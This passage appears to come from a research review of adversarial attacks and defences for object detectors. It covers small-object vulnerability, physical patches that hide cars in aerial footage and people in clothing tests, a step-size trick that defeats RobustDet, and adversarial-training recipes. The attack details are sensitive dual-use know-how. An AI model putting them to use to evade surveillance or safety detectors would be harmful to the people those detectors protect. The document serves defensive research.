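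DN-DETR is harder to reconcile with their explanation, because it had the lowest clean accuracy on small objects but lost the smallest share of it. The difference was larger when Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent network of similar size. DN-DETR lost 47% of its accuracy on small objects, compared with 57% for FCOS and 62% for Faster R-CNN, which both started from higher scores. All three lost 39% or 40% on large objects. Low clean accuracy therefore does not by itself lead to a large relative loss.

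The gap between sizes can also disappear. A version of DN-DETR whose backbone had only ordinary pre-training lost 64% on small objects, 63% on medium and 62% on large. It was less robust overall than the version in the table, mainly because it lost more on medium and large objects.

These scores do not show how many small objects the detector missed, because false boxes also affect them. When COCO's evaluation code calculates AP for one size class, it ignores unmatched boxes of other sizes but counts those of that size as errors, so small false boxes can lower AP_S even if the detector still finds every small object. Daedalus shrinks boxes and OSFD can break a large object into fragments, so both could lower AP_S in this way. Li and colleagues do not split their error breakdown by size, so it is unclear how much missed objects and small false boxes each contribute.

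### Transferred perturbations and random noise

In a transfer attack, even undefended detectors keep much of their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to compute perturbations on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and YOLOv3 with its usual Darknet-53 backbone. They then tested these perturbations on many detectors, using all 5,000 COCO validation images. The relative losses of AP included these:

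| Target | Small objects (%) | Medium objects (%) | Large objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| DETR with ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| GLIP with Swin-L | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Grounding DINO with Swin-B | 11.9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 (source detector) | 20.8 | 17.7 | 22.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues also tested perturbations from two other sets of source detectors. Across all three sets of perturbations and 23 detectors, small objects had larger percentage losses than large objects in 66 of 69 comparisons. The three exceptions all involve YOLOv3, and one is nearly a tie, with losses of 4.7% and 4.9%.

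Nguyen and colleagues describe the gap between small and large objects as smaller in newer detectors, which is true of some differences in percentage points, but the ratio often grew. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost twice as much on small objects as on large ones, while Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost eight times as much. Newer detectors thus resist transferred attacks mostly on medium and large objects. An average over all sizes would make such a detector look safer than it is for finding distant pedestrians.

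Small objects lost a larger percentage of their score than large ones, but not necessarily more points. Nguyen and colleagues do not give clean scores for each object size. Li and colleagues tested an undefended Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, which scored 24.3 on small objects and 52.6 on large ones. From those starting scores, a 27.2% loss on small objects would be 6.6 points, and a 13.5% loss on large objects would be 7.1 points.

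Nguyen and colleagues report the effect of their random-noise control only for all object sizes combined, which is a more serious limit. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 5.3% to noise and 15.1% to the attack. Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 2.5% to noise and 4.1% to the attack, so noise alone caused a loss more than half as large as the attack did. If noise also harms small objects more than large ones, part of the size gap is not due to the adversarial pattern, but the study cannot show how much.

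#### Why noise might harm small objects more

A simplified calculation suggests that noise should indeed be worse for small objects. Suppose the detector's evidence for an object were the average of one value over all its pixels. Independent noise of typical size σ would change that average by about

σ / √n

where n is the number of pixels. An object of 16×16 pixels has 256 of them, so the average changes by σ/16. For an object of 128×128 pixels the change is σ/128, eight times smaller, because the random increases and decreases cancel out over the larger area.

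An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can push every pixel in a harmful direction. If each pixel changes by ε, the average shifts by ε for both objects, regardless of their size. The effect of a transferred perturbation should fall between these cases, because its pattern only partly fits the target. This explanation remains a conjecture, because real detectors do much more than average pixels and nobody seems to have tested it for small objects under attack.

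Nguyen and colleagues tested FCOS with ResNet-50 against a set of perturbations that did not use this detector as a source. It lost 20.8% on small objects and 11.1% on large ones. Against another set, which also used FCOS and SSD as sources, the losses were almost equal, at 30.6% on small objects and 30.1% on large ones.

The added sources made the attack stronger in general, but that does not explain the whole change. FCOS with a ResNet-101 backbone was not a source in either case, and its gap shrank only from 11.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Direct access to a detector therefore seems to make the attack affect objects of different sizes more equally, though not always. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 was a source in both cases and still lost more on small objects, by 9.6 and 7.9 points. The trained detectors in the tests by Li and colleagues also kept a gap under a white-box attack, so noise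 averaging cannot be the only cause.

### How far a small box can move

Small boxes tolerate less error in position. If a box of width w shifts sideways by d pixels, the overlap shrinks by d and the jointly covered width grows by d, so

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

A shift of 6 pixels leaves a 16×16 box with an IoU of 10/22, or 0.45, which is too low to count as correct even for AP50. A 128×128 box keeps an IoU of 122/134, or 0.91, after the same shift. Solving the formula for d gives the largest sideways shift that each box can tolerate:

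| Box | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.75 | IoU of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 pixels | 5.3 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 32×32 pixels | 10.7 pixels | 4.6 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 128×128 pixels | 42.7 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 3.3 pixels |

For the smallest box, an error of half a pixel is already too much at the strictest of COCO's ten thresholds.

Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured how much small shifts in box position reduce average precision (AP). He moved each box that Mask R-CNN predicted on COCO by one pixel in a random direction, either horizontally, vertically or diagonally. AP fell by 23.1% for small objects, 5.9% for medium ones and 1.4% for large ones. When he used the annotated boxes as predictions and shifted them the same way, AP fell by 41.7%, 13.4% and 1.7%.

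The loss is greater for the annotated boxes because they start with a perfect IoU and pass every threshold, while Mask R-CNN's own boxes failed many of the strict thresholds even before the shift. If a perfect 16×16 box moves diagonally by one pixel, its IoU drops to 0.78 and it fails four of the ten thresholds. A 128×128 box drops only to 0.97 and still passes all ten.

Enlarging or shrinking Mask R-CNN's boxes by one pixel did less harm, lowering AP by about 8% for small objects and 4% overall.

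These tests show that the score is more sensitive for small objects, but not that attacks exploit this, because Borji moved boxes directly and did not attack any images. He also points out that box size makes no difference if the shift is proportional to it. Faster R-CNN predicts corrections relative to anchor size, so if an attack changes a correction by 0.1, an anchor 16 pixels wide moves by 1.6 pixels and one 128 pixels wide moves by 12.8, and both have the same IoU afterwards. Small objects are therefore affected more only when the errors are of similar size in pixels, such as those caused by the limited resolution of a feature map.

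Sensitivity to position probably explains much of the low score of small objects on clean images. It is a less convincing explanation for their extra loss under attack in the tests by Li and colleagues, whose attack raised only the classification term. The gap between AP50 and AP75 narrowed under that attack, which suggests that slightly misplaced boxes were not the main problem. Sensitivity to position matters more for attacks that shift boxes, but measuring its effect would require AP50 for each object size. Both Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report scores by size only as averages over all ten thresholds.

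### Other possible causes

Several features of detectors could make small objects easier to miss. Researchers have tested some of these features on clean images, or with attacks on one kind of object, but have not isolated each feature's effect on small and large objects under the same attack.

#### Coarse feature maps

On the coarsest feature map, a 16×16-pixel object covers a quarter of one cell, while a 128×128-pixel object covers 4×4 cells. If an attack corrupts a few cells, the detector may still be able to identify a large object from its remaining cells, but a small object may have none left.

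Feature pyramids help detectors find small objects in clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that such designs stop working properly under attack, which would explain why all three detectors scored so low on small objects. They did not test this by removing the pyramid from a detector and repeating the attack.

Faster R-CNN and FCOS used features at several scales, while the version of DN-DETR tested used only one. With ConvNeXt-T backbones, Faster R-CNN led DN-DETR on small objects by 5.9 points in clean images but by 0.3 points under attack. FCOS's lead over DN-DETR shrank from 6.7 to 1.5 points. Both leads also shrank in relative terms, so the lower scores under attack do not fully explain the change.

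We would expect this if the attack cancelled the benefit of the extra scales. But DN-DETR also uses queries and attention differently from the others, and either difference could have made it more robust on small objects. So although the role of feature maps is established for clean accuracy, it is still a conjecture for attacks.

#### Few matching candidate boxes

A vanishing attack has to suppress every good candidate box on an object, and a small object may have fewer of them. Suppose the detector places a square box of exactly the right size at every point of a grid with a spacing of 8 pixels. If a 128×128 object is centred on a grid point, 61 of these boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. For a 16×16 object in the same position, only one does. If the small object lies midway between grid points in both directions, the best IoU is 0.39, so no box reaches 0.5.

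A feature pyramid reduces this difference by placing small boxes on a finer grid. With 32×32 boxes every 4 pixels and 128×128 boxes every 16 pixels, an object centred on a grid point has 13 good candidates at either size. The finer grid helps less when an object is much smaller than the detector's smallest reference box. A 16×16 object inside a 32×32 box has an IoU of only 0.25 with that box, so the detector depends on box regression to turn the box into a good candidate.

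The arithmetic describes the boxes before the detector corrects them, and the correction may be enough to make up for the poor start. Attacks may hide small objects because those objects have fewer candidate boxes, but this is a conjecture. The method by Miller and colleagues could help test it, since it separates proposal failures from classification failures.

#### Low confidence margins

Small objects may also fail more often because detectors give them lower confidence before any attack. Suppose four small objects have confidences of 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, while four large ones have 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector outputs all eight. If an attack lowers every confidence by 0.2, three small objects fall below the threshold but only one large one does.

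In this example, the attack has the same effect on every score, yet detection of small objects still drops more. Low margins cause the detector to miss some objects in clean images and leave others close to the threshold, where a slight disturbance can remove them. Robustness would then depend on clean accuracy, as Li and colleagues claim, but small objects would also lose a larger share of their clean accuracy.

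The low-margin explanation applies equally to random noise, so it does not require a weakness specific to attacks. It remains a conjecture because none of the results by size includes each object's confidence before and after the attack. A test could compare small and large objects that had the same confidence before the attack. If the small objects still disappeared more often, low margins could not be the whole explanation.

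#### Reliance on context

A small object contains little detail, so a detector may depend more on what surrounds it. A 16×16 object has only 256 pixels for an attacker to change, but a whole-image perturbation can also change thousands of pixels around it. The object's small area therefore offers little protection if the detector combines information across the image.

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha and colleagues found that their context patches succeeded less often as the patches became smaller. This result concerns patch size, not object size, but it suggests that a patch confined to a small object may be too small to work well, whereas a patch on the surroundings is not limited by the object's size.

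The architecture also affects how much of an object's surroundings the detector uses. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage detectors. They attribute this partly to Faster R-CNN's features drawing on a smaller part of the image than YOLOv4's. Such features should be less sensitive to local changes farther away.

Small objects may be more vulnerable than large ones to attacks on their context, but this is still a conjecture because these tests do not compare the two under the same attack.

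### Cars and aircraft seen from above

Objects in aerial images are often small and close together. Attacks on these images provide a practical test of whether small objects fail more often, although the studies do not report results by object size.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead views. They placed patches on a car's roof or on the ground around it, and chose each pattern to minimise the highest objectness score in the image. They filmed one scene from 40 metres up a building and another from a drone at 60 metres.

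When the patches were inserted digitally into images from the 40-metre scene, those on the roofs reduced the cars' objectness by 71% on average, and those around the cars reduced it by 81%, even though they left the cars themselves unchanged. Random patterns reduced it by 29% on the roofs and 22% around the cars, so the adversarial pattern added to the effect.

In the physical tests, printed patches on the car's roof had a stronger effect than those placed around the car, the reverse of the digital result. For a grey car standing in the sun, the roof patch reduced objectness to 25% of its original value, while the patch around the car reduced it to 43%. For a white car in the same conditions, the figures were 29% and 75%.

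Across the physical tests, the average reduction ranged from 25% to 80%, although the paper's text gives the upper end as 85%. These tests compared cars with and without an adversarial patch, but did not include a printed random pattern. Since random patterns reduced objectness by 22% to 51% in the two digital scenes, some of the weaker physical results could come simply from covering part of the car or changing its surroundings.

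Cars look smaller from a greater height, but comparing results from 40 and 60 metres does not isolate the effect of object size, because the cameras and scenes also differed. The digital and physical results disagree here too. Digitally inserted roof patches reduced objectness by 88% in the 60-metre scene and 71% in the 40-metre scene. Printed patches were weaker from 60 metres. They reduced objectness by 49% on the grey car in the sun, compared with 75% from 40 metres, and by 25% on the white car, compared with 71%. One possible reason is that the camera also records the patch with fewer pixels from a greater height.

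#### How much a random patch explains

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital tests for the 40-metre scene and added AP scores. Their physical results are those of Du and colleagues. The detector's AP on clean images was 56.2, and it changed as follows:

| Position of the patches | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
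|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Around the car on three sides | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On two sides of the car | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee conclude that the adversarial patterns caused most of the loss, not the presence of a patch. Their results support this only for patches on two sides of the car. On the roof, a random pattern caused a loss of 36.2 points, which is 72% of the loss caused by the adversarial pattern. On three sides, random patterns caused 59% of the adversarial loss.

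The random patches around the car halved AP even though they did not cover it and reduced objectness by only 21% on average. Some cars may have been near the detection threshold, where a small drop in objectness is enough for the detector to miss them, or the patches may have caused false boxes that lowered precision. Either would lower AP, so AP alone cannot distinguish between them.

Which pattern was strongest also depended on whether it was measured by objectness or AP. When Woo and Lee simulated different weather while optimising the roof patch, the resulting pattern reduced objectness by 54%, compared with 73% without simulated weather, but AP fell to 4.1 rather than 6.0. A larger average reduction in objectness does not necessarily make the detector miss more cars.

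*ARMOR* (2026), which tests defences on images of the same street, includes a random roof patch to measure how much any patch disturbs the detector. This control is especially important for small objects. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), a 32×32 patch in a 416×416-pixel image takes up a larger share of the image than 44.5% of the objects in COCO do. Such a patch could completely cover many of these objects, whatever its pattern.

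#### Aircraft

Random patches did much less damage in tests on aircraft. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, attacked ten detectors, including several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN, SSD and a detector with a Swin backbone. Random patterns placed on the aircraft left between 76% and 97% of the clean AP. Adversarial patterns computed on the target detector left between 6% and 84%.

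The difference from the car results may come from how much of each object the patch covered. Lian and colleagues scaled the patch to each aircraft so that it always covered the same proportion. The detectors, images and object classes also differed, so the two studies do not show that aircraft are more robust to covering than cars. They do show that the effect of a random patch in one test cannot be assumed to hold in another.

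Lian and colleagues also placed patches beside the aircraft. In white-box tests, seven of the ten detectors lost more AP to these patches than to patches on the aircraft. YOLOv5n, a small one-stage model, kept 84% of its clean AP with the patch on the aircraft but only 39% with the patch beside it. YOLOv2 showed the opposite pattern, keeping 6% with the patch on the aircraft and 21% with the patch beside it. Attacking the area around an object is therefore effective against many aerial detectors, but not equally against all.

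### Infrared images and tiny targets

Infrared cameras record heat, so they are useful in poor light. Recent attacks on infrared detectors mostly try to hide people and vehicles. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the shape of a patch to hide people and tests the patch digitally and physically. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which simple patches fooled pedestrian and vehicle detectors.

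*AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch attack that weakens the features that make a target stand out and moves them closer to those of the background. If this succeeds, the detector treats the target as background, which Miller and colleagues call a background classification failure. The same objective could suit an attack on a tiny target, whose features may already be similar to the background's, but this is a conjecture.

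Results for people and vehicles may not apply to objects only a few pixels wide. A camera can resolve the shape or pattern of a patch on a person, whereas an entire tiny target may appear as a small bright spot. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no research specifically on adversarial attacks against small objects. The infrared studies cover attacks on another kind of camera but leave the effect of very small target size largely unexplored.

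## General adversarial training and the errors it leaves

General adversarial training trains the detector on attacked images in the hope of reducing all its errors, without targeting missed objects, false boxes or small objects in particular. Without a defence, the three COCO detectors tested by Li and colleagues scored close to zero under attack. With the best training method in that study and the same ResNet-50 backbone, their AP under attack was 37% to 41% of what the undefended versions reach on clean images, but only 23% to 27% for small objects.

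### How each method chooses its training attack

A detector's loss has several terms, so there are several ways to attack a training image. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang argued against the obvious choice of raising the whole loss, because the gradients of the classification loss and the box loss differ in size and often in direction. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the box loss by 2, an attack on the sum brightens the pixel and does less damage to the boxes than it could.

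Their method, MTD, keeps the two losses apart while it computes the attack:

1. It starts from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. From there, it takes one step that raises only the classification loss and, separately, one step that raises only the box loss. This gives two attacked versions of the image.
3. It calculates the overall loss for both versions and trains the detector on the one with the higher loss.

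Zhang and Wang tested MTD on VOC with the one-stage detector SSD and perturbations of up to 8/255. Under an attack on the classification loss, AP50 was 1.5 without a defence, 18.3 after training on the summed loss and 29.1 after MTD. But MTD lowered AP50 on clean images by a third, from 72.1 to 48.0. On COCO, AP50 on clean images fell from 39.8 to 27.8, while the score under RAP, an attack on region proposals, rose from 2.8 to 16.5.

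CWAT (class-aware adversarial training, 2021) addresses a different imbalance. In a photograph of nine people and one dog, the people contribute most of the loss, so an attack that raises the plain sum mostly targets them. As Li and colleagues describe it, CWAT gives each object i a weight that depends on how many objects of its class the image contains:

L_cwa = Σ w_i · l_cls,i + Σ w_i · l_box,i

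If the weights were inversely proportional to these counts, the dog would have as much weight as the nine people together. But the weights do not depend on size, so a distant person in a crowd gets the same weight as one in the foreground.

RobustDet (2022), which Li and colleagues call AARD, is designed to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Its adversarial image discriminator classifies each image as clean or attacked, and the detector's convolutions adapt accordingly, so the detector can learn partly separate features for the two cases. This is meant to remove the need to compromise between them. On clean VOC images, RobustDet reaches an AP50 of 75.4, only 0.8 points below an undefended SSD.

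### Smaller attack steps defeat RobustDet

RobustDet's published AP50 under an attack on the classification loss was 41.5. Li and colleagues reran the released code and model with the same budget of 8/255, changing only the attack's step size. AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of an undefended SSD.

The earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole budget. If such an attack starts from the clean image, it can only change each pixel by −8, 0 or +8 brightness levels. Li and colleagues used steps of 2, which allow nine values and let the attack correct its direction gradually. They found that the discriminator worked only against large perturbations and that several small updates easily got past it. The detector then presumably treats the attacked image as clean, and it has learned little resistance for such images.

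MTD and CWAT held up better in the same re-evaluation. The table gives AP50 on VOC for clean images and for images attacked through the classification loss. "Plain" adversarial training uses images perturbed to raise the whole detection loss.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
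| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |

The three working methods perform almost equally well, so MTD's large advantage over plain training has disappeared. This may be because Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues started from detectors already trained on clean images. Li and colleagues next examined the choice of starting weights, which mattered far more than the choice between these training attacks.

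### Starting from a robust backbone

All these methods started from a backbone pre-trained only on clean ImageNet images. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and the VOC training set has only 16,551 images. Li and colleagues therefore moved part of the adversarial training to ImageNet, which has far more images. Their recipe leaves the detector's architecture unchanged and has three main parts.

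#### An adversarially pre-trained backbone

The detector starts with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to classify attacked ImageNet images. This takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but several such backbones are publicly available, so most users don't need to repeat it.

In a controlled comparison on Faster R-CNN, changing only the starting weights to those of a robust backbone raised AP50 under attack from 19.0 to 29.0, which was 10.0 of the 13.2 points gained by the full recipe. Clean AP50 also rose, from 58.5 to 64.7. Li and colleagues also extended adversarial training from ordinary starting weights to ten times its usual length, but the score levelled off well below that of the full recipe.

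#### A low learning rate for the backbone

Training on the detection data can erase the robustness that the backbone brings with it. Li and colleagues therefore let the backbone's parameters change at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the detector. They also replaced the usual optimiser with AdamW, which many recent detectors use. With AdamW, the backbone's learning rate had a large effect:

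| Backbone learning rate, relative to the rest | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

At the full rate, the detector lost most of the benefit of the robust backbone. When the backbone was frozen, it never adapted to detection, yet the detector scored only 2.2 points lower under attack than with the best setting.

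#### "Free" adversarial training

With ten attack steps per image, ordinary adversarial training needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network for each update of the detector. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for both the image and the parameters in a single backward pass, so it can update the perturbation and the detector together. It repeats this four times on each batch of images, carrying the perturbation over each time, and makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset. The total computation is then similar to that of training without attacks.

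This shortcut barely reduced robustness. AP50 under attack was 32.4 with the full ten-step method and 32.2 with the free version. Using two repetitions instead of four raised clean AP50 from 69.7 to 75.7 but lowered AP50 under attack to 25.7.

#### Results and cost on VOC

With the complete recipe, plain adversarial training of Faster R-CNN reached 32.2 AP50 under attack, up from 19.0. CWAT and MTD, which choose the training attack more carefully, reached 32.2 and 30.8, so they still showed no clear benefit over plain adversarial training. The gain was smaller for SSD, between 4.5 and 6.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's higher input resolution.

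The recipe reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images but does not eliminate it. Faster R-CNN scored 10.7 points lower than its undefended version, about half the 21.9-point drop under plain adversarial training. SSD still lost 18.0 points.

#### Why the early layers matter

Li and colleagues attribute the backbone's importance to the way a perturbation grows as it passes through a network. If the early layers amplify it, the later layers receive a much larger disturbance. They tested this on an image classifier by training only one half of a ResNet-50 on attacked images. The network classified 38.6% of attacked images correctly when they trained the early half, but only 9.9% when they trained the later half. This supports their explanation, though the experiment did not involve a detector.

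A Lipschitz constraint limits the growth directly. It requires that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

so the network's output can change by at most K times the size of the perturbation. The limits of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each enlarge a disturbance by a factor of 1.5 can together enlarge it by a factor of 58, whereas layers with a limit of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. LipSSD, presented in July 2026, brings such constraints to object detection.

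Even a limit of 1 does not rule out an attack on the whole image. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. If each changes by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 16, and the output scores may change by as much. A tighter limit would reduce this possible change, but it would also restrict how strongly the detector can respond to real differences between an object and its background, so it may reduce clean accuracy.

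### What small objects gain

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison on COCO with a budget of 4/255, and reported the scores by object size. For Faster R-CNN, AP changed as follows:

| Training and backbone | Small, clean | Small, attacked | Large, clean | Large, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ResNet-50 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 4.1 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
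| Recipe, robust ResNet-50 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
| Recipe, robust ConvNeXt-T | 19.3 | 7.4 | 46.8 | 28.7 |

Under attack, the robust ResNet-50 added 1.5 points on small objects and 6.7 on large ones. The relative gains were much closer, at 37% and 43%. ConvNeXt-T, which resists attacks on ImageNet better than ResNet-50, added another 32% on small objects and 29% on large ones.

In all three adversarially trained versions, the score under attack was about four times as high for large objects as for small ones. General adversarial training raised both scores but did not close the gap. On clean images and without any defence, the score for large objects is only about twice that for small ones.

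For the other two detectors, the robust ResNet-50 improved detection of small objects less than detection of large ones, even in relative terms. FCOS gained 33% on small objects and 47% on large ones, and DN-DETR gained 36% and 56%.

#### The cost on clean images is also higher

Small objects pay more for this protection. Compared with the undefended detectors, the recipe with ResNet-50 reduced AP on clean images by these percentages:

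| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 38 | 27 | 23 |
| FCOS | 38 | 27 | 25 |
| DN-DETR | 36 | 25 | 20 |

In all three, adversarial training makes the detector worse at finding small objects before any attack, and the attack then removes a larger share of what is left, as the comparison of clean and attacked scores by size showed. A developer who looked only at the loss under attack would miss the first reduction.

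The loss of accuracy on clean images is serious for a camera that has to find distant pedestrians, because it affects every frame, whereas attacks may be rare.

#### Better pre-training can narrow the gap

In a comparison by Li and colleagues, better adversarial pre-training improved detection under attack proportionally more for small objects than for large ones. They used two versions of ConvNeXt-T with the same architecture but different adversarial pre-training, which classified 44.4% and 48.8% of attacked ImageNet images correctly. With the better version, Faster R-CNN's AP under attack rose from 6.1 to 7.4 on small objects (a 21% gain) and from 27.2 to 28.7 on large ones (6%). FCOS gained 19% on small objects and 4% on large ones, and DN-DETR gained 20% and 12%.

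For Faster R-CNN, much of this advantage came with better clean accuracy on small objects, where the score rose from 17.1 to 19.3. Clean accuracy explains DN-DETR's gain less well, because its clean score for small objects fell slightly, from 13.9 to 13.4, while its score under attack rose from 5.9 to 7.1. Better pre-training may therefore make small-object detection more robust even when it doesn't improve clean accuracy, but two versions of one backbone are too few to establish this.

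Li and colleagues also moved computation to the backbone by adding layers to ConvNeXt-T and shrinking the detection-specific parts. All three detectors improved overall on both clean and attacked images. On small objects under attack, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 7.4 to 7.8 and FCOS's from 8.6 to 9.0, but DN-DETR's fell from 7.1 to 6.9.

Stronger backbones thus reduce small-object failure but do not eliminate it. Faster R-CNN's best score of 7.8 is less than a third of the 24.3 that an ordinary detector reaches on clean images. Li and colleagues suggest designing adversarial training for small objects and using components that separate foreground from background better, because false negatives and background errors remained the main errors under attack.

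### Training on a mixture of attacks

The training attacks described so far raise the detector's loss without targeting a particular error. Winter and colleagues tested whether a detector learns more from published attacks with different aims. They took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO and trained them further on attacked VOC2007 images. Of the four attacks they used, CAA and EBAD aim to cause wrong labels, OSFD distorts features, and Phantom Sponges adds false boxes. In training sets that mixed attacks, each original photograph appeared in only one attacked version.

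Part of the improvement came from further training on clean VOC images, which alone raised YOLOv3's AP under a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the training and test images. The classification success ratio (CSR), the share of objects found with the right label, rose from 42.1 to 60.9, but AP_loc, which ignores labels, hardly changed. The fairest baseline for the defended detectors is therefore a detector further trained on clean images.

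The next table gives AP for YOLOv3. EBAD has a budget of 50/255 here, which visibly distorts the images.

| Further training on | Clean images | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Half OSFD, half EBAD | 71.9 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 |

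Each detector was most resistant to the attack it had trained on, and protection against the others varied. Training on Phantom Sponges helped least, probably because it adds the same perturbation to every image. The even mixture came close to the better single-attack result against each of EBAD and OSFD. A mixture with three quarters OSFD images scored slightly higher on clean images, at 73.0, and scored 64.8 against EBAD and 68.9 against OSFD.

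#### Which errors the mixture removes

After training on OSFD alone, YOLOv3 had an AP_loc of 66.6 and a CSR of 62.7 under EBAD. Training on the even mixture of OSFD and EBAD images raised AP_loc to 72.5 and CSR to 73.7. CSR rose almost twice as much, so the EBAD images mainly helped the detector keep the right labels.

Under OSFD, the main change was that false boxes no longer dominated the result. After further training on clean images, YOLOv3 had an AP_loc of only 5.2 and a CSR of 22.3, so its mean precision could be at most 0.23, the ratio of the two. After training on OSFD, the scores were 73.8 and 78.1, which raised the limit to 0.94.

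Adversarial training can leave errors when the training attack has a different aim from the attack used in testing. Training Faster R-CNN on EBAD raised its CSR under OSFD from 22.2 to 64.8, so the detector again found most objects and labelled them correctly. But AP_loc reached only 41.0, which limits mean precision to 0.63, compared with 0.92 on clean images. Training against wrong labels had apparently left many false boxes. Adding OSFD images to the training set raised AP under attack from 33.7 to 63.6.

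The mixture lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 6.9 points, from 80.4 to 73.5, but YOLOv3's by only 3.9.

Winter and colleagues also tried replacing some attacked images with clean ones to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. When only a quarter of YOLOv3's training images contained a CAA perturbation, clean AP rose from 72.2 to 74.2, but AP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. They concluded that it is better to attack the whole training set. Robustness fell less when OSFD was the training attack. AP under OSFD was 64.1 with a quarter of the images attacked, compared with 69.1 with all of them attacked.

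#### Resistance to known perturbations

These scores are much higher than those of Li and colleagues, but the tests are not equivalent. Li and colleagues computed a new attack on each trained detector, while Winter and colleagues reused their earlier attacks and do not describe recomputing them after training.

The test perturbations do not appear to have been adapted to the defence. YOLOv3 trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with a weaker version of EBAD, and an attack computed on the trained detector would be unlikely to raise its score. The training may therefore have taught the detector to handle familiar perturbation patterns, and a new white-box attack could still reduce its score considerably.

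The benchmark has no vanishing attack, so the experiment also does not show how well mixed training protects objects from attacks meant to hide them. Winter and colleagues did not break the results down by object size.

### Training against patches

Robustness to faint whole-image perturbations need not extend to patches, so Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined the two in training. Their method builds on the recipe with a robust backbone and prepares each training image as follows:

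1. It gives each annotated box a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position near the centre of the box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to infer the box from the patch.
2. It scales the patch to the box. For a box of 100×100 pixels, the patch measures 40×40.
3. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half where the loss reacts most strongly to changes in the pixels.
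4. It changes the pixels in these squares by up to 64/255 and also adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

One backward pass provides all the gradients, so the number of objects in the image hardly affects the amount of computation. Training Faster R-CNN on COCO took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier recipe.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors mainly on people, with three attacks designed to hide them. AdvPatch is a printable patch. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes such a pattern look like ordinary camouflage. The clothing tests used a computer-generated person in front of photographed backgrounds. In each case, the researchers computed the attack on the defended detector. AP50 for Faster R-CNN was:

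| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered images | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

All three attacks are designed to make the detector miss a person, so these results apply directly to missed objects. PBCAT's training did not include the clothing patterns, yet it nearly doubled AP50 against AdvTexture and raised it by 42% against AdvCaT, compared with the whole-image recipe.

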